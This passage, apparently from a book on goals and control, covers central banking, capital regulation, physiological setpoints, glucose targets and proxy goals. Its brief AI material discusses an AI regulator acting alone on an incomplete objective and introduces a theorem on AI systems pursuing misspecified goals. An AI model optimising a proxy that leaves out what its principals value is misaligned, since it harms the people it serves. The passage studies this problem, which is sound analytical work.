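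y = π − πᵉ + s,

so inflation raises output only if it is higher than people expected. Society's cost is π² + (y − k)². The number k is positive if society wants more output than normal, perhaps because taxes discourage work. The banker instead minimises π² + β(y − k)², and has society's own goal if β is 1.

Once wages are fixed, a little extra inflation would raise output, so the banker is tempted to create it. Wage-setters foresee this and ask for higher wages. Inflation then averages βk, and output is no higher than normal on average. A promise of zero inflation wouldn't help, because everyone knows the banker would break it after the wages were set.

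A banker with a smaller β is less tempted, so average inflation is lower. But such a banker cushions output less against shocks. A shock s moves output by s/(1 + β). The table gives society's average loss when k is 2, for shocks with a standard deviation of 2 or 6.

| Banker's weight on output, β | Average inflation | Cost with small shocks | Cost with large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 2% | 10.0 | 26.0 |
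| 0.66 | 1.3% | 7.8 | 24.5 |
| 0.31 | 0.6% | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| 0 (only inflation matters) | 0% | 8.0 | 40.0 |

The best β is about 0.31 with small shocks and 0.66 with large ones. In both cases it lies between zero and society's own weight, which matches Rogoff's finding that the ideal banker's weight on inflation is large but finite. When large shocks arrive, a banker chosen for a calm period can do worse than one who shares society's goal.

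The result holds only if the banker is tempted to push output above normal, wage-setters anticipate this, society cannot bind the banker to a rule, and the government leaves the banker in place when a shock makes the policy painful. If society could enforce the best rule, the loss with small shocks would be 6.0, lower than under any appointed banker. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, disputed the first condition in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), arguing that central bankers can simply aim for normal output. If k is zero, the best banker shares society's goal.

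New Zealand tried to bind its central bank governor with a contract. Don Brash, the governor who signed it, was surprised that it named him and not the Bank. McDermott and Williams report the minister's reply that the government could not sack the whole Bank but could fire him.

Rogoff's result qualifies the earlier argument that a controller gives people what they want only as far as its stated goal matches what they want. The argument holds for heating a room, because the room's temperature doesn't change in anticipation of what the thermostat will do. When the controlled system reacts to the controller's goal, setting a goal that deliberately differs from what people want can get them closer to it.

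### The capital ratio

Financial stability has no equivalent of the consumer price index. A banking system can look calm for decades while its risks build up, and crises are too rare for regulators to learn quickly whether a rule works. Regulators therefore control a proxy, the amount of capital each bank has.

Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. If loans go bad, the loss reduces the capital first, so depositors and other lenders are safe until the capital runs out. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed on a minimum ratio:

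capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk, then adding up the results. The example below compares a bank that holds 1,000 of ordinary business loans with one that holds 1,000 of assets the rules treat as much safer.

| | Loans at 100% weight | Assets at 20% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
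| Risk-weighted assets | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minimum capital | 80 | 16 |
| Leverage (assets divided by capital) | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Fall in asset values that wipes out the capital | 8% | 1.6% |

Both banks report a ratio of 8 per cent. The rule works as intended if the second bank's assets really are a fifth as risky as the first's. But if the weight is wrong and the assets are equally risky, the second bank is five times as fragile as its ratio suggests. In the United States, top-rated mortgage-backed securities carried a 20 per cent weight in the years before the 2008 crisis, and many of them lost far more than 1.6 per cent of their value during it.

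### How banks responded to the weights

The 1988 rules required no capital for a promise to lend if the promise lasted less than a year. Banks began offering companies 364-day credit lines, which carried almost the same risk as one-year lines.

The Basel Committee's 2004 rules, known as Basel II, allowed large banks to calculate many of the weights with their own models. Banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, so this should have made the weights more accurate, but it also let the banks influence the measurement regulators used to judge them.

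Matthew Plosser and João Santos tested for this in "Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models" (2018). They used large loans that several American banks had made jointly, so each bank had estimated the same borrower's risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and lending to safer customers can't explain the difference because the borrower was the same.

In "The Limits of Model-Based Regulation" (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks as they moved their loans to the new system in stages. Banks systematically underreported the risk of loans they assessed with their own models, especially where they had more to gain. They also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk.

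Neither study shows that most differences in risk weights come from gaming. In 2013 the Basel Committee estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation between banks reflected real differences in what they held. But when it asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers, their assessments differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points from a 10% benchmark.

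### Two more limits

After 2008 the Basel Committee added limits that depend less on banks' own estimates. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets and similar exposures, whatever their weights. The bank with 1,000 of assets at 20 per cent would need 30 of capital instead of 16, and its leverage could not exceed about 33. (The two rules count slightly different kinds of capital, which the example ignores.)

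The leverage ratio also has a loophole. A bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 30 meets the 8 per cent rule as long as its risk-weighted assets are no more than 375. It can therefore swap its safest assets for riskier ones, until the average risk weight reaches 37.5 per cent, without needing more capital. Regulators keep both rules because each limits a response that the other encourages.

The output floor limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Its risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 per cent of what the regulators' standard weights would give. If the standard weights give 1,000 and the bank's models give 400, the bank must use 725, and its minimum capital rises from 32 to 58. The floor can also penalise a bank whose models are right, so it reduces the room for manipulation but makes the requirement somewhat less accurate.

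The European Union has applied most of these final Basel rules since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor until 2030. Britain's regulator postponed its version to January 2027. The United States has not finished its version. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed expected to complete its rules shortly, but gave no date.

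The American proposal of 2023 would have raised the affected banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 per cent, and a 2024 revision would have raised those of the largest banks by 9 per cent. In March 2026 three federal agencies replaced the 2023 plan with new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). These would lower requirements by about 5 per cent, according to *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Without an agreed measure of financial stability, nobody can show which figure is closest to right, whereas a central bank that missed its inflation target by a similar margin would have to explain itself within months.

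### When to build a buffer

A fixed minimum capital ratio can make recessions worse. Banks that suffer losses may cut lending to stay above the minimum just when firms need to borrow. The countercyclical buffer, introduced after 2008, is extra capital that regulators require during a credit boom and release in a downturn.

The Basel Committee's 2010 guidance bases the buffer on the credit-to-GDP gap. This is the ratio of private-sector credit to national output, minus its long-run trend, in percentage points. For a gap of g, the guide is

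buffer = 2.5% × (g − 2)/8,

with a minimum of zero when the gap is 2 points or less and a maximum of 2.5 per cent when it is 10 or more. A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

The guidance tells authorities not to follow the formula mechanically, partly because the ratio rises whenever output falls. Suppose credit is 150 per cent of GDP, exactly on trend, and a recession then cuts GDP by 4 per cent. The ratio rises to about 156, and the formula gives a buffer of about 1.3 per cent when banks most need to use their capital. A long boom also raises the trend, so credit can grow quickly for years afterwards while the gap remains negative. New data can also change the estimated trend substantially after the authorities have acted.

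An authority may depart far from the guide. The Bank of England set the buffer at 2 per cent from July 2023, although the gap was negative and the formula gave zero. It wanted banks to have a buffer in ordinary times that it could release after an unexpected shock. This is reasonable, as the pandemic had shown that a crisis need not follow a credit boom. But a regulator that can override the formula for good reasons can also do so under pressure from banks or ministers, and outsiders will find it harder to tell why it did.

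### Goodhart's observation and Lucas's critique

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, described a problem of this kind in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. In the 1960s economists had found that they could predict quite well how much money people held from incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates. In 1971 the authorities abolished ceilings on bank lending and relied more on interest rates. Banks competed for deposits, and the broad money supply grew much faster than the economists' equations predicted. At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another, which increased the money supply without anybody spending more.

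Goodhart concluded, half as a joke, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers broadened this into a law about measures and targets. His British example is confounded, because the 1971 reform changed how banks did business just as officials began to rely on the equations.

Robert Lucas made a different argument in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). Economists at the time predicted the effects of a policy with equations of the form

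next state = F(present state, policy action, θ, shock).

They estimated the numbers in θ from past data, then used them to compare policies. Lucas pointed out that θ summarises how people make decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. This makes θ a function of the government's policy rule p, written θ(p). He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

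Suppose unemployment is

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

and that people have learned to expect 2 per cent inflation. An economist who looks at the data finds u = 6 − 0.5π and advises the government that 6 per cent inflation would cut unemployment to 3 per cent. The government tries it. Once people expect 6 per cent, the relationship becomes u = 8 − 0.5π, and unemployment is back at 5 per cent with higher inflation.

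Goodhart's remark describes what tends to happen to a regularity that officials use for control, without specifying a cause. Lucas gave a cause, which is that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect. His critique applies even if nobody uses a proxy or manipulates a measurement. On his account, an economist who knows what people want and what constrains them could in principle predict how θ will change, and the change may be welcome. Douglas's announcement, for example, was meant to change expectations in the government's favour. The reported risk of a bank's loans is closer to Goodhart's case, because the reports became less informative about risk once they determined how much capital the bank needed.

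The Fed's stress tests raise the same problem. Each year the Fed estimates how much capital large banks would lose in an imaginary recession, and the result affects how much capital they must hold. Its officials long resisted publishing the full models, partly because banks could then adjust their holdings to do well in the test without becoming safer. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said its aims were transparency, accountability and less volatile capital requirements. Publishing the models helps outsiders find mistakes in them but also shows banks what they miss.

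### Objectives that authorities cannot fully state

In "Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk" (2022), the economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann were fairly optimistic about regulators using AI for the routine supervision of individual banks, where data are plentiful and the rules are clear. They were much more worried about using it to protect the financial system as a whole.

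A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis only about once in four decades, and each differs from the last, so an AI has little to learn from. The authorities can also state their objective in advance only in very abstract terms, such as preventing severe disruption to the financial system. People settle the details during the crisis, including who should bear the losses and which laws the government may set aside. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) therefore proposed six tests for whether AI suits a regulatory task, including whether the authority can give the AI clear objectives and whether the rules stay fixed while it works.

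Over a weekend in March 2023, the Swiss government rescued Credit Suisse by using emergency powers to let UBS take it over without a shareholder vote. A machine whose goal included the vote as a hard constraint would have ruled out this solution, and one whose goal omitted the constraint could have overridden shareholders whenever that looked useful. Few people would have wanted to give a machine either goal the week before, and suspending the vote required someone with the political authority to do it.

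Human officials don't have a complete objective either, but they can consult ministers as events unfold. An AI system could also ask, so the argument is strongest against a machine that acts alone. But asking takes time, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect that as banks use AI to manage their money, a run that once took days could happen in minutes. They suggest that authorities prepare lending facilities that start automatically under certain market conditions. Someone would have to specify those conditions in advance, and banks that knew them could take more risk, expecting to be rescued.

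## Whether the body has setpoints

The human body stays near 37 °C in winter and summer, and textbooks call that figure its setpoint. People chose the inflation target, the capital ratio and the limit on waiting at ramp meters, but nobody chose this temperature. If the textbooks are right, a system can have a goal that nobody specified. But 37 °C might only be the temperature at which several processes happen to balance.

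### From Bernard to the thermostat

In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that complex animals can live freely in changing surroundings because the fluid around their cells stays nearly constant. He called this fluid the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this constancy homeostasis. Later writers described it in terms from control engineering, and teachers now often explain it with a thermostat or a car's cruise control.

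Bernard claimed that certain quantities in the body stay steady. Cannon made a stronger claim, according to Fitzgerald and Bean (2018) in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, proposing that the brain coordinates the body's systems to maintain goal values. The thermostat analogy goes further by adding a mechanism that compares a sensor's reading with a stored reference and corrects the error.

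A quantity can be steady without any of these. If somebody runs a bath with the plug out, the water drains faster as it gets deeper, until it drains as fast as the tap supplies it. The level then stays constant, and recovers if somebody scoops out a bucketful, but no part of the bath stores a target.

Physiologists have proposed at least four models of how the body keeps a quantity steady:

| Model | What determines the level | Effect of a lasting disturbance |
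|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | a reference that the body compares with what it senses | the level returns to the reference |
| Balance point, or settling point | opposing processes that cancel out | the level moves to a new balance |
| Two intervention points | an upper and a lower limit, with no control between them | the level drifts until it reaches a limit |
| Allostasis | a target that moves with predicted need | the target may move before the disturbance arrives |

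Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word allostasis in 1988 for their view that the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts blood pressure to suit, much as the cow in cold air warms up before its blood has cooled. Blood pressure falls during sleep and rises on waking, and if it had a fixed setpoint, at least one of those levels would be an error. Because a movable target can be fitted to any record afterwards, the model is testable only if someone can work out the target from the predicted need.

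### A radiator with no thermostat

Fitzgerald, a doctor in Adelaide, and Bean, a mathematician, illustrate the balance point with an imaginary radiator that has four heating elements. The first comes on when the room falls below 22 °C, and the others come on below 20, 18 and 16 °C.

If this radiator is in the room that loses 100 watts per degree, and each element supplies 1,000 watts, one element keeps the room at 21 °C when it is 11 °C outside. Two elements keep it at 19 °C when it is −1 °C outside. The room cools by only 2 degrees when the outdoor temperature falls by 12, although the radiator has no setting for either 21 or 19.

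Body temperature may work similarly, since shivering, sweating and changes in skin blood flow each begin at their own temperature. The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued in "Do Fever and Anapyrexia Exist?" (2004) that such a balance could explain body temperature without a setpoint.

Fever looks like good evidence against him, but the radiator can behave the same way. Somebody whose fever is rising may shiver and feel cold at 38 °C, then sweat at the same temperature when the fever breaks, as if a thermostat had been turned up and then down again. Suppose it is 11 °C outside, the room is at 21 °C, and all four of the radiator's thresholds are raised by two degrees. The second element comes on, although the room has not cooled, and warms it to 22 °C. When the thresholds are lowered again, the room cools back to 21 °C.

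*Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* (Fitzgerald, Grote Beverborg and colleagues, 2019) reports Romanovsky's more general point that physiological experiments can't easily settle the question, because the level and the body's responses may be identical with or without a setpoint.

An obvious objection is that the radiator's four thresholds are themselves setpoints. Fitzgerald and Bean reply that the body's responses would increase smoothly instead of in steps, so nobody would mistake them for several thermostats. However, a smooth response makes the two models harder to tell apart. The proportional controller in the heated room supplies

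2,000 + 900 × (20 − T) watts,

which looks like a rule with a setpoint of 20 °C. The same rule can be written as 2,900 + 900 × (19 − T), with a setpoint of 19 °C, or as 20,000 − 900T, with no setpoint at all. Nothing the heater does could show which is correct. Its designer could say which one was meant, but a body has no designer to ask.

### Comparing many people

Fitzgerald and Bean looked for evidence of setpoints in differences between people. Parathyroid hormone raises blood calcium. If people each have their own setpoint for calcium, and the body reaches it by adjusting this hormone, people with higher setpoints need more of the hormone, so calcium and the hormone should be positively correlated across a population. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so people with lower glucose setpoints should have more insulin, and the correlation should be negative. If the levels instead come from a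 balance, either correlation could be positive or negative.

Their analogy compares two towns. In one, every house has a thermostat, and people who like warmer rooms burn more fuel. In the other, every house has the four-element radiator. The leaky houses there are colder, so they have more elements running and burn more fuel.

The researchers found five published studies that had measured both quantities in normal populations for other reasons. These gave ten correlations:

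| Quantities | Group | People | Correlation | Sign a setpoint implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium and parathyroid hormone | women | 486 | −0.195 | positive |
| | men | 460 | −0.120 | positive |
| | women before menopause | 35 | −0.353 | positive |
| | women after menopause | 35 | −0.064 | positive |
| | men | 45 | −0.661 | positive |
| Glucose and insulin | women | 148 | 0.37 | negative |
| | men | 142 | 0.06 | negative |
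| | boys | 3,640 | 0.39 | negative |
| | girls | 3,434 | 0.42 | negative |
| | men and women | 3,247 | 0.0249 | negative |

All ten have the opposite sign to the one setpoints imply. Fitzgerald and Bean list two as not statistically significant. Some of the other significance levels look wrong. For example, a correlation of 0.0249 among 3,247 people would arise by chance about 16 per cent of the time, but the paper gives 0.01 per cent. One of the figures may be a misprint.

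Fitzgerald and colleagues later repeated the test on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and erythropoietin, the hormone that raises haemoglobin levels. None of the twelve correlations in eleven papers was significantly positive, although a setpoint would imply a positive correlation. New analyses of people with normal haemoglobin gave correlations of −0.08 for 2,417 men and −0.12 for 2,592 women. Both are reliably below zero but very weak, since the stronger accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

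The town with thermostats shows a gap in the test. Under proportional control, the heated room settled at 20 °C with the window shut, which took 2,000 watts, and at about 19.5 °C with the window open, which took about 2,440 watts. If these were two houses in that town, the colder one would burn more fuel, even though both have the same setpoint.

Even perfect thermostats can produce this pattern if people in leaky houses choose lower temperatures to save money. When it is 0 °C outside, a house that loses 80 watts per degree needs 1,680 watts to stay at 21 °C, while one that loses 120 needs 2,280 watts to stay at 19 °C. Fitzgerald and Bean rule this out by assuming that residents ignore heat loss when they choose a temperature. The equivalent assumption about the body is harder to defend, because somebody whose tissues respond weakly to insulin might also have a higher setpoint for glucose.

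The correlations are therefore evidence against a setpoint that the hormone reaches almost exactly and that varies independently of how well the hormone works. The thermostat analogy suggests a setpoint much like this. The correlations don't rule out setpoints that the body maintains less precisely.

Defenders of setpoints often use the term more loosely. In *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity*, Purnell and Le Roux (2025) defend a setpoint for body fat and compare it with those for glucose and blood pressure, which they describe as narrow ranges in which the body functions healthily, not single values. The correlations are not a serious problem for a setpoint of this kind, because the body need not correct differences within the range. But a range of acceptable values is a goal set, and it lacks the single stored number that made the thermostat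 a helpful analogy.

### A fixed value from reaction rates

A cell can regulate a quantity much more precisely than the radiator does, also without storing a reference. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* (Risvoll, Thorsen and colleagues, 2017) analyses small reaction networks in which one substance, E, controls the amount of another, A. In one network, E brings A into the cell, and A speeds up the breakdown of E.

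The cell makes E at a constant rate k. An enzyme breaks it down, and in the simplest case the enzyme is always fully occupied, so adding more E doesn't make it work faster. The amount of E then changes at the rate

dE/dt = k − V · A/(K + A),

where V is the fastest possible rate of breakdown and K is the amount of A that produces half that rate. E stops changing only when

A = k · K/(V − k).

If k is 1, V is 3 and K is 10, A settles at 5. When the cell starts using A faster, A falls below 5 and the breakdown of E slows. E builds up and brings in more A until A is back at 5. The amount of E accumulates the error over time, which engineers call integral feedback. The rate of use doesn't appear in the formula, so A returns to 5 however fast the cell uses it, as long as E can bring in enough.

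The number 5 comes from a ratio of reaction constants, and no molecule in the cell stores it. If k rises from 1 to 1.5, A settles at 10 instead of 5.

This makes the choice between a setpoint and a balance point less clear than the table of models suggests. The level of A depends on a balance between the production and breakdown of E, but A still returns to the same value after a lasting disturbance, as people usually expect of a setpoint.

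The return is exact only if the enzyme is fully occupied. Suppose it works at half speed when the amount of E is 1. A then settles at about 5.8 when E is 10, and at about 5.1 when the cell's demand has pushed E up to 100. Risvoll and colleagues used to describe such a system as missing a fixed setpoint. They now prefer to say that it meets a variable one, although the reactions are the same either way. The controller also has less work to do if the level can vary. They apply the idea to blood sodium, which varies with how much salt people eat.

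Natural selection could favour reaction constants that give a useful value of A, so a value can serve an organism even though no one chose it. But the equations don't show that the value is useful. A cell with a mutation that raised k to 1.5 would hold A at 10 just as firmly, even if that much A was poisonous.

### Body weight after the drug stops

Rats on a rich diet gain extra weight, and when they return to ordinary food, their weight falls to that of rats that never had the rich diet. Rats that have gone hungry also regain the weight they lost. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the kind of evidence that led researchers to propose a setpoint for weight.

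People also regain weight when they stop taking weight-loss drugs. In "Continued Treatment With Tirzepatide for Maintenance of Weight Reduction in Adults With Obesity" (2024), Louis Aronne and colleagues studied 670 people who had lost an average of 20.9 per cent of their weight in 36 weeks on tirzepatide, which reduces appetite. The researchers switched half of them, chosen at random, to a placebo. Over the next year the placebo group gained 14.0 per cent, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5 per cent.

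A settling point predicts much the same weight regain as a setpoint, so the regain doesn't show that the body was returning to a setpoint. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day and burns 25 for each kilogram of body weight will settle at 100 kilograms. If a drug cuts their intake to 2,000 kilocalories, their weight eventually falls to 80. When they stop taking the drug, their appetite returns, and in this model that alone brings their weight back towards 100. Müller and colleagues' figures for the energy in fat and lean tissue imply roughly 7,700 kilocalories per kilogram of weight, so about 14 of the lost 20 kilograms would return in the first year.

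Resistance that the simple model doesn't predict would be better evidence for a setpoint. Purnell and Le Roux report that people with obesity who have lost weight by dieting burn 15 to 20 per cent less energy a day than their smaller bodies would explain. At 80 kilograms, the person in the example could then eat only 1,600 to 1,700 kilocalories a day without gaining weight, instead of 2,000. Hunger signals also strengthen. Purnell and Le Roux write that the fall in energy use lasts until the lost fat has returned, and that no length of dieting has yet reset the level the body defends. They conclude that treatment has to be lifelong.

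This does look like feedback, but it doesn't explain why so many people have gained weight in the first place. Purnell and Le Roux argue that the brain becomes less sensitive to leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and that this raises the setpoint. They may be right, but a setpoint that rises whenever weight rises explains little unless somebody can measure the loss of sensitivity separately.

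The model with two intervention points fits this asymmetry better. In one version, the risk of starvation sets the lower limit and the risk of predation sets the upper one. Between these limits, weight drifts with food, habits and surroundings. Müller and colleagues suggest that the upper limit may be weak in people, so that the body resists weight loss much more than weight gain.

Müller and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. Studies of twins attribute between 31 and 85 per cent of the variation in body mass index to genes, but the 115 genetic locations linked to it explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Energy balance is also very hard to measure. In one closely controlled study, two ways of calculating it gave results that differed by 800 to 1,000 kilocalories a day, more than the drug's whole effect in the example. They suspect that if the body controls anything here, it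 is energy expenditure rather than weight.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

These disputes would be easier to settle with a general way of finding out what a system controls. The American control theorist William Powers developed one for living things. In Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, he argued that people and animals act to keep what they sense close to an internal reference, which he called a purpose. His test for the controlled variable goes like this:

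1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Disturb that variable, and work out how far it should move if nothing opposes the disturbance.
3. See how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves about as far as expected, drop the guess and try another variable. If it moves much less, check that the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable. If the guess was right, control should fail.

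Powers demonstrated the test with four cursors, which were short bars of light on a screen. A handle moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, while a computer pushed each one up and down at random. He asked people to choose a cursor and hold it steady.

To find out which cursor a person had chosen to control, Powers compared how much each cursor moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the random pushes were unrelated. The variances of unrelated influences add, so if each has a variance of 100, the cursor's position should have a variance of about 200. Over long runs, the cursors the person wasn't controlling moved about as much as expected, but the chosen one moved far less because the handle was cancelling the pushes. Control failed when Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, but not when he covered the others.

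People could also control less obvious things, such as the difference in height between two cursors. Both cursors then wandered up and down together, so an observer who tested only the position of each would have missed what the person was controlling.

The results also show why correlations can mislead. The handle's position typically had a correlation above 0.99 with the random pushes, which people could not see, and below 0.1 with the cursor they were watching. An experimenter looking for the best predictor of people's behaviour would have discarded the cursor, although it was their only source of information about the pushes.

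Watching a person without disturbing anything is a poor way to find out what they are controlling. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. The man on the left was keeping the knot over a dot, and his pen left a tangled line. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out what he was doing, and many thought he was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13 per cent of the 203 people who were new to the video got it right. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped, as 5 of 40 got it right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

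The test identifies what a system controls, which may not be what anybody wants it to control. If the thermostat is in a living room with a fire, the test would correctly reject the cold study's temperature as the controlled variable, even if the owner bought the heating to keep the study warm.

The test also can't distinguish a stored reference from a balance. The four-element radiator partly opposes cold weather, so it would pass if the tester counted partial opposition as control. Nor does the test show how much someone would sacrifice to keep the variable steady, which depends on their cost function.

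Whether the test reveals a purpose depends on what "purpose" means. *Living Control Systems* describes the knee jerk as control. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts, resisting the stretch. By Powers's definition, the reflex has a purpose, which is to keep the muscle at a certain length. Most people mean more than that by "purpose" and would not say that the leg intended to kick.

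### Normal blood sugar in intensive care

Doctors who know what level a healthy body maintains still have to decide whether to aim for it in a sick one. Blood sugar often rises in critical illness, because the body responds less to insulin and makes more glucose. Critically ill patients with high blood sugar are more likely to die, so an obvious treatment is to give insulin until the level is normal again.

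The first large trial supported this. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, a plan for pooling the results of such trials, reports that in 2001 a single hospital tested a tight target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre in 1,548 surgical patients and that it reduced deaths. A second trial there, of 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no fewer deaths. Many professional organisations nevertheless recommended tight control.

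The NICE-SUGAR trial then tested intensive glucose control in 42 hospitals. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 adults who were likely to need at least three days of intensive care. The target for blood glucose was 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre in one group and 180 or less in the other. In the second group, staff gave insulin only when glucose was above 180 and phased it out if glucose fell below 144.

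| | Tight target | Looser target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received insulin | 97% | 69% |
| Average blood sugar (mg/dl) | 115 | 144 |
| Patients with severe low blood sugar (40 or less) | 206 of 3,016 (6.8%) | 15 of 3,014 (0.5%) |
| Deaths within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

The tight target led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. The odds of dying were 14 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 28 per cent, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The staff knew which target each patient had, which could have affected other parts of the patient's care, but was unlikely to affect whether deaths were recorded correctly. The trial was also far larger than the earlier ones.

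A value that is normal in health is therefore not necessarily the right target in illness. One reason may be that a healthy body can reach it more reliably. The pancreas responds to glucose continuously, whereas nurses take occasional readings and adjust a drip, and in NICE-SUGAR even the average in the tight group was above the target range. If readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 20, an average of 95 puts about one reading in 340 below 40, while an average of 144 puts about one in ten million there. Severe low blood sugar can quickly damage the brain, so a less precise controller should aim further above the dangerous range.

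High blood sugar may also be partly a sign of how ill somebody is, in which case lowering it would not treat the illness. The high level might even help the body cope. The trial showed that the tight target was worse, but it wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

American guidelines changed their blood glucose target to 140 to 180 mg/dL in 2009, according to *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients*. Doctors then extended a similar range to hospital patients who were not critically ill, although NICE-SUGAR had not studied them.

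A Belgian trial of more than 9,000 patients, published in 2023, suggests that the harm depends on how doctors pursue the target. Software guided the insulin doses in the tight-control group, and neither group received early feeding through a vein, which raises blood sugar. Tight control made no difference to deaths or to how long patients needed intensive care, though severe kidney injury and one kind of liver trouble seemed less common in that group.

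Some doctors have proposed basing the target on each patient's usual glucose level, estimated from HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. Somebody with diabetes might then have a higher target than somebody without it. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* used patient records to estimate what such a policy would do. The estimated rate of death in intensive care within 30 days was 6.56 per cent with personal targets, 6.52 per cent with the looser NICE-SUGAR approach and 6.46 per cent with the care patients had actually received. These differences are well within the margin of error, and a randomised trial could still find a benefit. However, doctors who set a personal target are assuming that a patient's usual level when well is the right one to aim for when they are ill.

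## Why stated and intended goals come apart

The tight blood sugar target in the NICE-SUGAR trial was exact, but patients did worse when doctors pursued it. A better goal would have helped them. It would not have helped the user in the S2C example, because the request for low overshoot was already sensible and clear. The controller just didn't meet it.

### Too many bottles

Wiener wrote in a 1960 article that if a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, unsalable stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

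Wiener gave no figures, so suppose a bottle costs 20p to make and sells for 30p, customers buy at most 100,000 a month, and the factory has fixed costs of £4,000 a month. The machine's score is the number of bottles it makes.

| Bottles made in a month | Bottles unsold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | £1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | £6,000 |
| 130,000 | 30,000 | £0 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | −£14,000 |

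Up to 100,000 bottles a month, output is a good proxy for profit, since each extra bottle adds 10p. Beyond that, each one loses 20p. An owner who tested the machine at low output would find nothing wrong with it. If the machine then made 200,000 bottles a month for half a year, the owner would lose £84,000 and have 600,000 bottles in store. Stopping at 100,000 a month would have earned £36,000 over the same period.

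A machine rewarded for each month's reported profit instead would overproduce too, because of how accountants usually treat unsold stock. They record it as an asset worth what it cost to make, and spread the fixed costs over all the bottles made. At 200,000 bottles, each one carries 2p of fixed costs, so the 100,000 that sell appear to have cost £22,000. The books then show a profit of £8,000, which is £2,000 more than if the factory had made only what it could sell. The profit stays overstated until someone accepts that the remaining bottles won't sell and writes them off.

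### Five causes

The factory can go wrong in other ways, and most of them have counterparts in traffic, banking or engineering.

| Cause | In the bottle factory | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity left out | the score ignores unsold stock | Doyle's cost function had no term for errors in the model |
| A proxy that stops tracking its object | reported profit rises while the owner loses money | average travel time covered only vehicles that finished their trips |
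| A boundary or time horizon drawn too narrowly | the machine skips furnace repairs because only this month counts | limits on delay at each junction favoured flats at the edge of the city |
| Changed conditions | a drinks company switches to cans | the Fed's 2020 goal suited a decade of low inflation |
| People or machines that exploit the wording | a manager paid per bottle makes tiny ones | banks offered 364-day credit lines |

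The causes overlap. A short horizon could equally explain the unsold stock, because the harm comes months after the machine makes the bottles. Identifying the cause still matters because different causes need different repairs. If the score omits a quantity, the owner can add it. If conditions have changed, the goal may have been exactly right when it was written. A target of 100,000 bottles earns £6,000 a month until sales fall to 60,000, and then it loses £6,000 a month. Setting a date to review that target would help more than rewording it.

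Wording that someone is exploiting is harder to fix because that person adapts to the fix. If the owner starts paying the manager by weight of glass, the manager can switch to thick bottles. Bank regulators had the same problem with risk weights and the leverage ratio.

### How bad an incomplete goal can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about the first cause, a goal that leaves something out. They describe the world by L numbers called attributes, such as the amount of money in the bank or the quality of the air. The function U(s) gives the value of a state s to a person who wants as much as possible of every attribute. A second function, C(s), defines the limits of the world, and a state is physically possible exactly when C(s) ≤ 0. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute, so anyone who has reached the limit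 of what is possible can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

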